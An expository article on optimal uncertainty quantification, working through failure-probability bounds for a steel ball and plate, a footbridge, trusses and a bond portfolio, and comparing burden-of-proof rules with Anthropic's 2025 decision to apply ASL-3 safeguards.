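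If the analyst knows N moments of an input, N + 1 further canonical moments are free. The solver can set each of these to any number between 0 and 1, and a fixed calculation converts them into positions and weights that match the known moments exactly. In the original version, the positions are the roots of a polynomial and the weights come from linear equations. Jin and Sun found that this calculation can become inaccurate when two positions nearly coincide, so they obtain both positions and weights from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix. The technique applies to fewer problems than mystic because it needs independent inputs with known moments and has no direct way to use an average of the response, such as the steel ball's average hole area.

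It also does not reduce the number of combinations. The reactor problem had nine important inputs with two known moments each, so every candidate distribution required 3⁹ = 19,683 evaluations. One run of the reactor simulation takes about 20 minutes, so evaluating a single candidate would take roughly nine months. Stenger and colleagues replaced the simulation with a fast statistical approximation, called a surrogate, built from 1,000 runs. Even then, the computation took a day for each temperature threshold. The surrogate accounted for about 92% of the variation in runs not used to fit it. The resulting bound applies to the surrogate, so an error in the surrogate near the failure threshold could make the real system look safer than it is.

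### Cheaper evaluations

Jin and Sun faced even more evaluations because they split each input's range into sections and used the moments within each section. With five inputs, eight sections and two moments per section, one candidate distribution requires 24⁵, or nearly eight million, evaluations. Instead, they draw random combinations from the candidate distribution and count the share that fail. Combinations with tiny weights are rarely drawn, but they contribute little to the failure probability. Sampling reduced the computation for their high-dimensional problems by a factor of up to 100, with a relative error below 1%. They also reuse the same random numbers for every candidate, so that chance is less likely to decide which of two similar candidates looks worse.

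Sun and Liu use a neural network to make the search smoother. They first run the physical model on inputs spread across the permitted range and label each result as a pass or a failure. They then train a network to predict the label as a number between 0 and 1. Because the network's output changes gradually, the computer can follow its slope. Each evaluation is also orders of magnitude faster than a run of the physical model. The search deducts a penalty when a candidate violates the constraints.

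This speedup introduces two further sources of error. The network may misclassify inputs near the edge of the failure region, where the worst distributions often have their point masses, and a penalty discourages constraint violations without ruling them out. Jin and Sun report that penalty methods become inaccurate when there are many constraints, because the penalties outweigh the failure probability. The search is also still not guaranteed to find the global maximum. Sun and Liu reduce the chance of missing it by repeating each search about 50 times from random starting points and keeping the best result.

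In *Optimal Bounds on Nonlinear Partial Differential Equations in Model Certification*, McKerns, Alexander and colleagues (2019) had a similar difficulty in computing the response function itself. To predict where a shock forms in a fluid model, they had to solve two equations whose solution is very sensitive to the initial guess. They therefore started several local searches from the centres of grid cells. In a separate run of about 110,000 solutions, at most five failed to reach the required accuracy in any of the cases they tested.

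### Problems that can be solved reliably

In a convex optimisation problem, every local maximum is also the global one, and standard software finds it efficiently. Han, Tao and colleagues (2013), in *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, identified conditions under which the method leads to a convex problem. For a failure probability, these conditions hold if the set of failing inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two failing inputs stays inside the set. Known averages must also be of the inputs themselves, but upper limits can apply to averages of convex functions of the inputs, such as squares.

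The proof works by merging point masses. If two of them lie in the same convex failure region, the analyst can replace them with one at their weighted average position. The merged point mass still lies in the failure region, the average input is unchanged, and the average square cannot rise, so the constraints still hold. Merging limits the number of points needed and removes the jumps from the calculation.

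One test of the approach used a variable drawn from a standard bell curve, which exceeds 0.75 with a probability of 0.227. Knowing only the variable's mean and mean square gives an upper bound of 0.640 on that probability. Adding a limit on its average absolute value lowers the bound to 0.532, which took about a tenth of a second to compute on a laptop. An older convex method, which cannot use that limit, needed the first six moments to get a lower bound than this, 0.496.

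Han and colleagues also describe a dual form of the problem, which approaches the bound from above. For the footbridge with the 12 mm average, the relevant graph is 0 for Y below 0.5 and 1 from there on. Any straight line that stays on or above this graph gives a valid upper bound, equal to the line's height at the average, Y = 0.1. The line 2Y gives 0.2, which is optimal. The line 0.1 + 1.8Y is also valid but gives 0.28. A poor choice of line therefore overstates the risk but cannot lead to an unjustified "safe". The hard part is checking that the line, or its equivalent for many inputs, stays on or above the graph everywhere, which for a complicated response function is itself a search for a global maximum.

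The dual form cannot directly use the independence of the inputs, because independence is not a statement about an average. An analyst can leave independence out and still get a valid bound, but the bound may be much looser. In the footbridge example with oscillations of 2 cm and 1 cm, it rises from 0.28 to 0.50, because without independence heavy crowds might always come on warm days.

Information sets defined by averages have long been studied outside engineering. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls them moment ambiguity sets and traces them to work in the 1960s on generalised Chebyshev inequalities. Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2015) identified which problems in distributionally robust optimization a computer can solve efficiently and which it cannot, including some with independent inputs. For problems that cannot be solved efficiently, they proposed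 conservative approximations, which may overstate the risk but are quick to compute. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2025), in *Tractable reformulations of DRO problems over structured optimal transport ambiguity sets*, found efficient methods for certain problems where the analyst has samples of several independent quantities.

No algorithm is likely to handle every case. Owhadi and colleagues point out that even a quadratic optimisation problem whose objective curves the wrong way in just one direction is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large instances in a reasonable time. They expect some problems in their framework to be just as difficult.

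## What has the method found about real engineering systems?

Most published applications of optimal uncertainty quantification calculate bounds for a formula or simulation of an engineering system rather than for the system itself. Researchers use these models because they can't, for example, make a reactor lose its coolant thousands of times to see how often the fuel overheats.

| System | What the bounds apply to |
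|---|---|
| Steel ball fired at a steel plate | A formula fitted to 56 real shots |
| Electrical tower in an earthquake | Equations for the vibration of an elastic frame |
| Magnesium plate hit by a steel ball | Neural networks trained on simulated impacts |
| Roof truss under load | Equations for the forces in its members |
| Nuclear reactor losing coolant | A statistical approximation of a simulation |
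| Portfolio of US government bonds | An imaginary portfolio, valued with real interest rates |

None of these studies compared a verdict with the failure record of a system in use. They show how tight the bounds are and what determines them, but not how often the verdicts are right.

### A steel ball and a steel plate

The most fully worked example is the steel ball from the earlier sections. A gun at the California Institute of Technology fires balls 1.778 mm across at plates of the same steel. Three inputs vary: the plate's thickness h (1.524 to 2.667 mm), the angle θ between the ball's path and a line perpendicular to the plate (0 to 30 degrees), and the ball's speed v (2.1 to 2.8 km/s). Failure again means the ball does not go through the plate.

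The response function that Owhadi and colleagues use is a formula fitted to 56 shots. It has two parts. The first is the ballistic limit v₀, the speed below which the ball makes no hole:

v₀ = 0.579 × (h / (cos θ)^0.448)^1.40

Above that speed, the area of the hole in square millimetres is

10.4 × (h / 1.778)^0.476 × (cos θ)^1.03 × [tanh(v/v₀ − 1)]^0.468.

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the hole grows quickly just above the ballistic limit and more slowly after that. When the analysis assumes the response function is known, it treats this formula as exact and ignores the scatter of real shots around it.

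As before, the inputs are independent and the average hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². The table shows how the upper bound falls as facts are added to these assumptions. Each of the three "also" rows adds one fact to those in the 37.9% row.

| What the analyst knows besides the average area and independence | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| Oscillation of each input, using McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
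| Oscillation of each input, using the optimal bound | 43.7% |
| The formula and the range of each input | 37.9% |
| Also: the median angle is 15 degrees | 36.5% |
| Also: the median speed is 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| Also: the angle is always 30 degrees | 28.0% |
| The formula, with all inputs spread evenly over their ranges | 3.8% (exact value) |

The first two rows use the same information. Thickness alone can change the hole area by up to 8.86 mm², speed by 7.20 mm² and angle by 4.17 mm². The margin is the lowest permitted average, 5.5 mm². Applying the two-input formula from the previous section to just thickness and speed already gives the optimal bound.

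A reader can check the 37.9% by hand because the worst scenario involves only two plate thicknesses, the thinnest and the thickest in the allowed range. Every shot hits square-on at 2.289 km/s, the ballistic limit of the thickest plate, so the thick plates stop the ball. In the thin plates it makes a hole of 8.86 mm². The average hole area must be at least 5.5 mm², so at least 5.5/8.86 = 62.1% of the shots must hit thin plates, and at most 37.9% can fail. This speed is the worst case because a faster ball would also go through the thick plates, while a slower one would make smaller holes in the thin plates, so more of the plates would have to be thin.

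The worst angle is zero because a slanting shot, although it penetrates less easily, makes a smaller hole when it does get through, and the average must still reach 5.5 mm². At 30 degrees the hole in a thin plate shrinks to 7.64 mm², so at least 72.0% of plates must be thin, which gives the 28.0% in the table. The 36.5% comes from a mixture where half the shots hit square-on and half hit at 15 degrees.

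The figure of 30.0% for the median speed is slightly too low, though the difference hardly matters here. If every shot travels at 2.45 km/s and arrives a little over 26 degrees from the perpendicular, then by the formula the thickest plates stop the ball and the thinnest get holes of 7.91 mm², so the ball can fail to go through on 30.5% of shots. This scenario is consistent with the information, so the search that returned 30.0% must have stopped just short of the maximum.

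### What the worst case says about the plate

Owhadi and colleagues use the worst scenario to find the weak points of a system. Because only the thickness varies in this one, they conclude that lowering the maximum angle or narrowing the range of speeds would not reduce the bound, while reducing the uncertainty in thickness probably would. (The narrower range of speeds would still have to include 2.289 km/s.)

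According to the formula, even the slowest ball, arriving at 30 degrees, goes through any plate up to 2.35 mm thick. If the supplier could guarantee that no plate was thicker than that, the upper bound would drop from 37.9% to zero without any more information about speeds or angles.

This advice applies to the bound, though, and the true failure probability may respond differently. If the inputs are spread evenly, the failures come from thick plates hit by slow or slanting shots, and a faster gun would prevent many of them.

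### Are the bounds too loose to use?

The upper bound of 37.9% is about ten times the 3.8% that follows from evenly spread inputs. With a tolerance of 5%, an engineer who assumed an even spread would call the system safe. The method would classify it as indeterminate, because 5% lies between the upper bound and the lower bound of zero. The lower bound is zero because a gun that made a 6.5 mm² hole with every shot would fit all the assumptions and never fail.

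Owhadi and colleagues rightly attribute the gap to missing information, but that information may be expensive or impossible to get. Jin and Sun provide a way to judge how much is enough. In five groups of test cases, they choose the true input distributions themselves, so they can estimate the true failure probability. They then calculate bounds using only certain facts about the inputs and see how close the bounds come to that estimate.

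The study's largest case is a magnesium alloy plate, 10 cm square and 3.5 mm thick, hit by a steel ball at about 200 m/s. The plate fails if its back bulges by 0.93 cm or more. The ten uncertain inputs are the ball's speed and nine properties of the metal, each within 10% of a reference value. The true failure probability in the model is 1.34%.

| Known about each input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
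|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 | 100% |
| Range and average | 0 | 32.2% |
| Range, average and average square | 0 | 8.9% |
| Probability of each of eight sections of the range | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| Probability, average and average square in each of eight sections | 1.31% | 1.36% |

The last row is very close, but it requires 24 numbers for each of ten inputs. Jin and Sun calculated these numbers from distributions they had chosen, whereas an engineer would have to measure them. An engineer who could do that accurately would already know most of each input's distribution. Jin and Sun acknowledge that anything beyond ranges and averages is often hard to obtain.

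The interval in that row is also narrower than the calculation can support. Each failure probability was estimated from 50,000 random combinations of inputs. For a probability of 1.3%, the typical random error of such an estimate is about 0.05 percentage points, which is as wide as the interval. In a five-input test problem, two runs with the same information and the same number of combinations gave upper bounds of 29.9% and 30.3%.

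The upper bound on the probability of failure depends on the kind of information as well as the amount. With four numbers per input, an engineer could learn the probabilities of four sections of the input's range, or the probabilities and averages of two. For the magnesium plate, four sections give an upper bound of 11.4%, and two sections with averages give 7.2%. Information lowers the bound only if it concerns the region around the failure threshold. In one simple test case, the input follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the system fails when the input is above 0.7, which happens 24.2% of the time. Knowing the probabilities of two, four or eight equal sections gives the same upper bound, 50%, because the section containing 0.7 always begins at zero and all of its probability might lie above 0.7.

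### Rare failures

The objection is strongest for rare failures. Jin and Sun raised the threshold for the magnesium plate step by step, each time using the probabilities and averages of four sections. When the true failure probability was 10%, the upper bound was 11.8%. When it was 0.1%, the upper bound was 0.67%, nearly seven times the true value, and the lower bound was almost zero.

A roof truss with eight uncertain inputs gave a much larger gap. Its true failure probability was about one in two million. With only the input ranges known, the upper bound on that probability was 1. The most detailed information that Jin and Sun used lowered the bound to about one in 11,600, still about 170 times the true value. The lower bound stayed at zero throughout. If the tolerance were one in a million, the roof would meet it, but the verdict would still be indeterminate. Part of the gap arose because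 they used detailed information for only four of the eight inputs, to keep the computation manageable.

The roof is also a rather artificial case. To make failure rare enough, Jin and Sun counted it only when the force in a member exceeded the member's strength by 125,000 newtons. The model also limits the roof's sag to 3 cm, but it measures any excess in metres and compares it with the same number, 125,000, so sagging can never count as a failure.

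Aviation's tolerance of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is far below anything in these tests. An upper bound that small would require either very detailed information about the inputs or a hard physical limit, like the guaranteed plate thickness, to rule the failure out completely or nearly so.

### A tower in an earthquake

Owhadi and colleagues also applied the method to trusses, frames of straight bars joined at their ends, to test whether it could handle a response that unfolds over time and depends on many inputs. The response function takes the ground's acceleration during an earthquake, solves the equations for how the frame vibrates, and returns the strain in every bar. The structure fails if any bar reaches its yield strain, beyond which the bar no longer springs back to its original length.

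The analyst knows the earthquake's magnitude M and the distance R from its focus to the site, and as little else as possible. An empirical formula by the engineer Luis Esteva gives the peak ground acceleration on firm ground, in metres per second squared, with R in metres:

12.3 × 10⁶ × e^(0.8M) / (25,000 + R)².

At a distance of 25 km, a magnitude of 6.5 gives about 0.9 m/s² and a magnitude of 7.5 gives about 2.0.

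The rest of the information set describes the shaking. The source sends out 20 successive impulses. In each of three directions, an impulse can have any strength up to the peak, positive or negative, and its average strength is zero. Each impulse lasts at most six seconds, and the average is between one and two, so the whole earthquake lasts 20 to 40 seconds on average. The rock between the source and the site reshapes the waves. Owhadi and colleagues did not assume the rock had been surveyed, and described its effect with 20 random coefficients whose distribution is unknown.

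This avoids choosing a typical earthquake, but it still relies on the strong assumptions that the impulses are independent and that each averages zero. The most damaging earthquake would push the tower back and forth in time with its own sway, and independence makes a long run of such pushes improbable. If real impulses tend to follow a rhythm, the true earthquake may lie outside the information set, and the upper bound could be too low.

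McKerns and colleagues applied the method to a smaller problem with an even more sensitive response, a shock in a simple model of a viscous fluid between two walls. At the lower of the two viscosities they tried, raising the flow speed at the left wall by one part in 1,000 moves the shock from the middle to 62% of the way to the right wall. They report that the method gave more accurate bounds than random sampling with less computation. This result also comes from equations alone and was not compared with measurements of a real fluid.

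### Using the bounds to design a plate

An engineer can also run the calculation backwards to find what properties a material would need to be classified as safe. Sun and Liu did this for a magnesium plate of the same size, again hit by a steel ball at 200 m/s. Five properties of the metal were uncertain, with ranges based on laboratory measurements. They ran 2,000 simulated impacts, each taking about 200 seconds, and used 1,500 to train a neural network for each failure threshold and the other 500 to test it. They reported that the networks' error was below 3%.

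With only the ranges and averages known, the optimal upper bound was lower than McDiarmid's and higher than an estimate from 12,000 random samples with evenly spread inputs. When the true distributions had two humps, also knowing the average squares made almost no difference, but knowing the average cubes narrowed the gap sharply. In Jin and Sun's ten-input case the average squares helped a great deal, so there is no general rule about which facts are worth collecting.

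Sun and Liu then varied the average yield stress, the stress at which the metal begins to deform permanently, and held the other averages at the middle of their ranges. For each value they calculated the upper and lower bounds on the probability that the back of the plate bulges by 1 cm or more. This produced a map with safe, unsafe and indeterminate regions. A designer can pick a tolerance and read off the lowest average yield stress at which the plate would be certified as safe.

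The reported bounds are both 1 when the average yield stress is below 205 megapascals, which would mean the plate is certain to fail whatever its other properties. That cannot be right given the stated information, though it would be the clearest "unsafe" verdict in any of these studies. The yield stress can be anywhere from 200 to 250 megapascals, so an average of 205 still allows about one plate in eleven to have the highest value. A lower bound of 1 would mean that even those plates always fail. If every permitted plate failed, raising the average could not reduce the failure probability, but on the map it does. The search for the lowest failure probability probably stopped too early.

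### A bond portfolio in 2008

The application furthest from engineering is in finance. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Chen, Flood and Sowers, 2015), a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, treats a stress test as a certification problem. A stress test estimates how much a bank or a portfolio would lose under bad conditions. The paper used real interest rates but an imaginary portfolio of 30 US government securities, with maturities from one to 30 years and equal amounts of money in each.

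The inputs are changes in interest rates, and the response is the loss. Rates for different maturities move together, so the inputs are far from independent. Chen and colleagues reduced them to two uncorrelated factors that account for more than 99.9% of the variation in bond values, then transformed those into two independent factors. They call the work optimal uncertainty quantification, but they used McDiarmid's inequality rather than the optimal bound.

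Their guarantee is about the expected loss. Suppose a risk officer tries N scenarios and averages the losses. Except with probability ε, the true expected loss is higher than this average by less than

κ × √(ln(1/ε) / 2N),

where κ, the McDiarmid distance, measures how much the two factors can change the loss. For a period in 2013, κ was 0.2536. With 64 scenarios and an ε of 5%, the margin is 3.9% of the portfolio's value. Chebyshev's inequality, the usual alternative when the distribution is unknown, gives 56%. The number of scenarios matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues note that the main US test of large banks used only two, and with two the margin would be 22%.

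Across successive six-month periods from 2006 to 2014, κ was highest at the end of 2008, in the worst of the financial crisis. The margin grows in proportion to κ, so if κ doubles, the risk officer needs four times as many scenarios for the same guarantee. The certificates were therefore weakest when regulators most needed them, a few months before the Federal Reserve began an emergency stress test to restore confidence in the banks.

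A certificate issued just before the crisis is more worrying than a weak one issued during it, which at least gives no false assurance. Chen and colleagues estimated the behaviour of the factors from recent data and assumed that it stayed the same within each six-month period. A certificate based on calmer months would have looked stronger but been a poor guide to the months that followed.

They also assumed that the portfolio was too small to move the market and that no policymaker would step in. Neither assumption is reliable for a large bank in trouble, whose own sales can push prices down further. Engineers can often bound a component's behavior, but Chen and colleagues see no way to bound in advance how badly a human operator might err. They expect the approach to work better for single portfolios or trading algorithms than for whole firms.

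## What can be done when the verdict is indeterminate?

When optimal uncertainty quantification returns an indeterminate verdict, the calculation also produces the scenarios that prevent a definite one, and these help to show what to find out next. If nobody can find out more, someone still has to decide what to do with the system, because the mathematics does not determine that choice.

### The experiment loop

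Owhadi and colleagues propose that the analyst examine the scenarios behind the two bounds and look for an experiment that could rule those scenarios out. The result shrinks the information set, and the analyst recomputes the bounds. These steps repeat until the verdict is safe or unsafe, or the money runs out. Any assumption that strongly affects the bounds is also worth checking.

The footbridge with an average sag of 12 mm and a tolerance of 0.15 has an upper bound of 0.20 on its probability of failure. This bound comes from a hypothetical bridge that sags by 60 mm on one day in five and not at all on the others. To certify the real bridge, the engineer has to rule out this scenario and every other one in which the bridge fails on more than 15% of days. Finding out how often the deck sags by 30 mm or more might be enough. If it does so on only 10% of days, it can't reach 60 mm more often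 than that, and the verdict becomes safe.

### What a result could prove

Before paying for the experiment, the engineer can work out which results would be useful. The safe range runs from the lowest to the highest result the experiment could give if the system is safe. The unsafe range is defined the same way for an unsafe system.

For the footbridge, the safe range is 0 to 40% of days, because sags of 30 mm or more on over 40% of days would by themselves raise the average above 12 mm. The unsafe range is 15% to 25%. An unsafe bridge sags by at least 60 mm on more than 15% of days, which contributes at least 9 mm to the average. The remaining 3 mm can account for sags of 30 mm on at most another 10% of days.

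| Where the result lies | Conclusion | Footbridge: days with a sag of 30 mm or more |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the safe range | The system is safe | Under 15%, or 25% to 40% |
| Only in the unsafe range | The system is unsafe | No such result |
| In both ranges | None | 15% to 25% |
| In neither range | At least one assumption is false | Over 40% |

A result of 30% would prove the bridge safe, even though it looks alarming, because with so many moderate sags, large ones could not also be frequent without raising the average. No result could prove the bridge unsafe, because a safe bridge could produce any result that an unsafe one could.

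A result outside both ranges contradicts the engineer's initial information, so the true scenario was not in the information set. But a result inside one of the ranges does not prove that the information is true.

An experiment's usefulness depends on the tolerance. If the footbridge's tolerance were 0.05 instead of 0.15, every result from 5% to 35% would be inconclusive.

The ranges above also assume that the engineer learns the exact share of days. Watching the bridge for 200 days gives only an estimate, and an estimate of 14% would not prove that the true share is below 15%. Owhadi and colleagues say the calculation can allow for measurement and sampling errors, but they leave the full treatment of random samples to later work.

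### A speed measurement for the steel ball

Owhadi and colleagues work through an example with the steel ball and plate, where failure means that the ball does not go through. The proposed experiment finds the share of shots that travel at 2.45 km/s or faster, the upper half of the speed range. They report these ranges:

| Tolerance | Safe range | Unsafe range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.900 |
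| 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.599 |

With these figures and a tolerance of 0.3, a 0.7 share of fast shots would prove the system safe, because no unsafe scenario has a share that high. A share of 0.5 would leave the verdict indeterminate.

However, the upper ends of the unsafe ranges are too low. The previous section described a scenario in which every shot travels at 2.45 km/s, which counts as fast, and the failure probability is 30.5%. This scenario fits all the stated information and is unsafe at all three tolerances. The unsafe range in each row should therefore extend to 1, so this experiment could not settle the verdict at any of the three tolerances.

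Another result in the same paper supports this correction for the two lower tolerances. When the angle is always 30 degrees, the highest failure probability is 28.0%, and the paper's formula gives a speed of about 2.5 km/s for every shot in that worst case.

The search for the upper end of the unsafe range evidently stopped too early, although Owhadi and colleagues ran it for about ten times as many iterations as it typically needs. The error makes the experiment look more decisive than it is. An engineer who measured a share of 0.7 and trusted the table would have certified the system without justification.

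### Choosing between experiments

If the budget covers only one of several experiments, one option is to pick the one whose safe and unsafe ranges overlap least. Owhadi and colleagues also offer a rule for an analyst who wants to pin down the failure probability itself. Suppose experiment E gives result c, and let A(E, c) be the scenarios that remain. The gap between the bounds is then

U(A(E, c)) − L(A(E, c)).

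For each experiment, the analyst finds the result that would leave the widest gap. The most predictive experiment is the one for which this widest gap is smallest. This is a minimax rule, which minimises the worst case, and the analyst can apply it knowing only the possible results of each experiment.

The rule was applied to the steel ball with six candidates for measurement: the mean and the variance (a measure of spread) of the thickness, angle and speed. The variance of the thickness was chosen first and its mean second. The lower bound stayed at zero whatever the result, so the gap always equalled the upper bound.

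But in that situation the minimax rule cannot rank the candidates. If an experiment gives the result that the current worst scenario would produce, that scenario stays in the information set and the upper bound does not change. Each of the six experiments therefore has a possible result that leaves the gap at 37.9%, so all six tie. The preference for thickness must have another basis, perhaps how quickly the bound falls as the result moves away from the worst one. The same problem arises with the footbridge, where the upper bound is still 0.20 if the deck turns out to sag by 30 mm or more on exactly 20% of days.

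The rule can distinguish between experiments when some of them could also raise the lower bound. The most extreme experiment would measure the failure probability directly, by finding the exact share of days on which the sag reaches 60 mm. Both bounds would then equal that share. When failures are rare, though, this takes an enormous number of tests, which the method was meant to avoid.

An analyst can also choose the experiment by using a model of the system to guess which results are likely. Owhadi and colleagues point out that a poor model would lead to more experiments than necessary but not to false bounds, because the guess affects only the choice of experiment and is not added to the information set.

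The same reasoning extends to a series of experiments, where the best second experiment depends on the result of the first. Owhadi and colleagues compare this to planning several moves ahead in chess, though they think Cluedo and Twenty Questions are better comparisons. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially, so a planner would have to explore only the most promising ones. Owhadi and colleagues say the idea needs more investigation.

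McKerns and colleagues later suggested using the method to plan work at beamlines, the stations where scientists study materials with intense beams. Instrument scientists currently rely on rough, very cautious estimates of how much beam time an experiment needs, and much of that time is wasted. The method could instead calculate the minimum time that guarantees good enough data. In their worked example, the shock in a viscous fluid, they compute bounds but do not test the experiment loop.

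### Who bears the burden of proof

When no further experiment is possible, or the decision can't wait for one, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the owner must prove that a bridge is safe before opening it, only the upper bound matters, and an indeterminate bridge stays closed. The same bridge stays open if an inspector must prove that it is unsafe before closing it, because then only the lower bound matters.

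Treating indeterminate systems as unsafe protects the public from the worst scenario. It also gives the owner, who is usually best placed to run more tests, a reason to pay for them. But it keeps many safe systems out of use, especially where failures must be very rare. With a tolerance of one in a million, for example, this rule would reject the roof truss in Jin and Sun's tests, even though the truss met that tolerance.

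Another option is to permit limited use. If the owner can exclude the conditions that cause failures in the worst scenarios, those scenarios are no longer possible, and the verdict may change to safe. The verdict for the steel ball would change in this way if the thickest plates were rejected. The footbridge's owner could limit the number of people on the deck, but would need to know how far the deck sags under the largest permitted crowd, and would have to enforce the limit on match days.

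Opening the bridge on fewer days is a weaker measure because it reduces the expected number of failures but may leave the probability of failure on each day it is open unchanged. Limited use can also supply new data, though only about the conditions the owner allows.

The owner might instead weigh the expected costs. Suppose a day's use of the footbridge is worth £1,000, and repairing the bearings if they work loose costs £8,000. Opening the bridge pays off on average if the failure probability is below 1,000/8,000, or 0.125. This break-even point acts as another tolerance, and the verdict is still indeterminate because it lies between the bounds of 0 and 0.20.

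The owner needs a rule for choosing when the probability is unknown. One rule is to avoid the worst possible outcome. With a failure probability of 0.20, opening the bridge loses an average of £600 a day, while closing it loses nothing, so the owner should close it. Another rule is to minimise how much worse the choice could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. That shortfall could be £600 a day if the owner opens the bridge and £1,000 a day if the owner closes it, so under this rule the owner should open it. Both rules are defensible, and the information set gives no reason to prefer either.

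### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without having settled whether the model was capable enough to need stricter safeguards against misuse. The main concern was that someone might use it to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The case is relevant because Anthropic had a default rule for an unresolved question. However, the company did not use optimal uncertainty quantification, and its announcement contains no information set, numerical tolerance or bounds on a failure probability.

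According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required stricter safeguards for any model that had reached a certain capability threshold, and for any model that the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore had to justify using lighter safeguards. It had not completed that case for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the stricter set, known as ASL-3.

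This was a form of limited use. Anthropic still released the model, but added programs called classifiers that monitor what users type and what the model writes, to block a narrow class of weapons information. The classifiers were not meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

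Applying the safeguards unnecessarily would have had fairly minor consequences. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add a moderate amount of computing and occasionally block legitimate requests. It could also remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

The company has since changed its approach. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards, but it no longer has a fixed list of required controls for higher levels of capability. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, which leaves the burden of proof on them, but says it cannot commit to following all its recommendations unilaterally. Every three to six months, it must publish a report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify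 the risks.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions went further by committing the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy has moved from treating unresolved cases as unsafe towards weighing advantages and disadvantages. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

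The difficulty of reaching a clear verdict also played a part. The Italian news report *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) explains that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, which made the thresholds hard to use as clear red lines. Anthropic had a similar problem with a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and too subjective. For this reason, it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model was judged to have crossed the threshold.

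By November, Anthropic had decided that it had met the current version of the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that bases this decision on what Anthropic expects from future models rather than on what it has observed in current ones. A document published a day earlier said that Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

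## What can be certified when the inputs are unlike those tested?

Optimal uncertainty quantification can give guarantees about untested inputs because it does not assume that operation will resemble the tests. It needs other assumptions instead, and these depend on how the inputs differ from those tested. Much depends on the declared range, the input values that the analyst says the system may meet.

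| What is new | Footbridge example | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often known inputs occur | Match days go from one in 100 to one in five | A fact about operation that stays true, such as a limit on the average sag |
| Untested inputs within the declared range | A crowd of 500, when no test went above 400 | The same, plus a limit on how fast the response can change |
| Inputs outside the declared range, or variables nobody declared | A crowd marching in step, when the analysis counts only its size | No certificate covers this |

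### Known inputs at new frequencies

The upper bound of 0.10 for a footbridge with an average sag of 6 mm depends only on that average and the 60 mm limit, not on the number of match days. With a tolerance of 0.15, the certificate holds for any fixture list that keeps the average sag at or below 9 mm. The owner can measure the average with a gauge, without waiting for rare failures. If a second team moves in and the average rises to 12 mm, the verdict becomes indeterminate.

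The average must be the one in operation. An analyst who kept using last year's 6 mm after the second team arrived would have a false information set, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. (Another approach, common for neural networks, is to allow only input distributions close to the one in the tests.)

### Carrying old results to new inputs

Engineers often have to work with legacy data, meaning existing test results that they cannot add to for financial, practical, legal or ethical reasons. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues, 2012) adapts the method to such data. Ordinary sampling statistics do not apply, because they assume that the test inputs were drawn at random from those the system meets in operation. The experimenters may have chosen the inputs for other reasons, so the failure rate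 in the tests may be far from the failure rate in use.

Two further pieces of information make the old results useful. The first is a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper bound on how fast the response can change as an input changes. Suppose the footbridge sagged by 40 mm under 400 people, and each extra person adds at most 0.1 mm. Then it can sag by at most 50 mm under 500 people, but it might reach the 60 mm limit under 600.

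This shows where failures are possible but not how often they happen. The second piece of information, the average performance in operation, limits the total probability of the failing inputs.

Certification needs both the average performance and the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly performance can change as the inputs change. A system with a known Lipschitz constant might still always receive an input at which it fails, if nothing is known about its average. If only the average is known, a few extremely good results could keep it high while the system failed almost every time. Sullivan and colleagues stress that test results at isolated points imply nothing significant about other inputs unless the analyst assumes some limit like the Lipschitz constant.

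### One test of one input

The simplest example has a single input, x, between 0 and 1. The response G can change by at most 1 for each unit of x, and its average in operation is at least 0.5. The system fails if G is 0 or less.

Before any test, the responses at two inputs can differ by at most 1. In the worst case, the response is 0 at one end of the range, where the system fails, and 1 at the other. If the system spends a share p of its time at the failing end, the average response is 1 − p. The average must be at least 0.5, so p is at most 1/2.

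Now suppose someone tests the midpoint, x = 0.5.

- If the result is 0.4, the response can fall to 0 only at inputs at least 0.4 away, such as x = 0.1. It can rise to at most 0.9, at an end of the range. Both happen if G(x) = x − 0.1. The average is then at most (1 − p) × 0.9, so p is at most 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 4/9.
- If the result is 0.5, the response can fall to 0 only at an end of the range, and can rise to 1 at the other end. Both happen if G(x) = x, and p is at most 1 − 0.5/1 = 1/2.
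- If the result is 0.6, no input is far enough away for the response to fall below 0.1. Failure is impossible, and the bound is 0.

These values agree with the closed-form bound that Sullivan and colleagues give for a test at any point z with result v. When v is at most z, the bound is 1 − 0.5/(1 − (z − v)), which gives 4/9 and 1/2 at the midpoint. When v is greater than 1 − z, it is 0. Some of their printed conditions overlap at the midpoint, but the direct argument determines which case applies.

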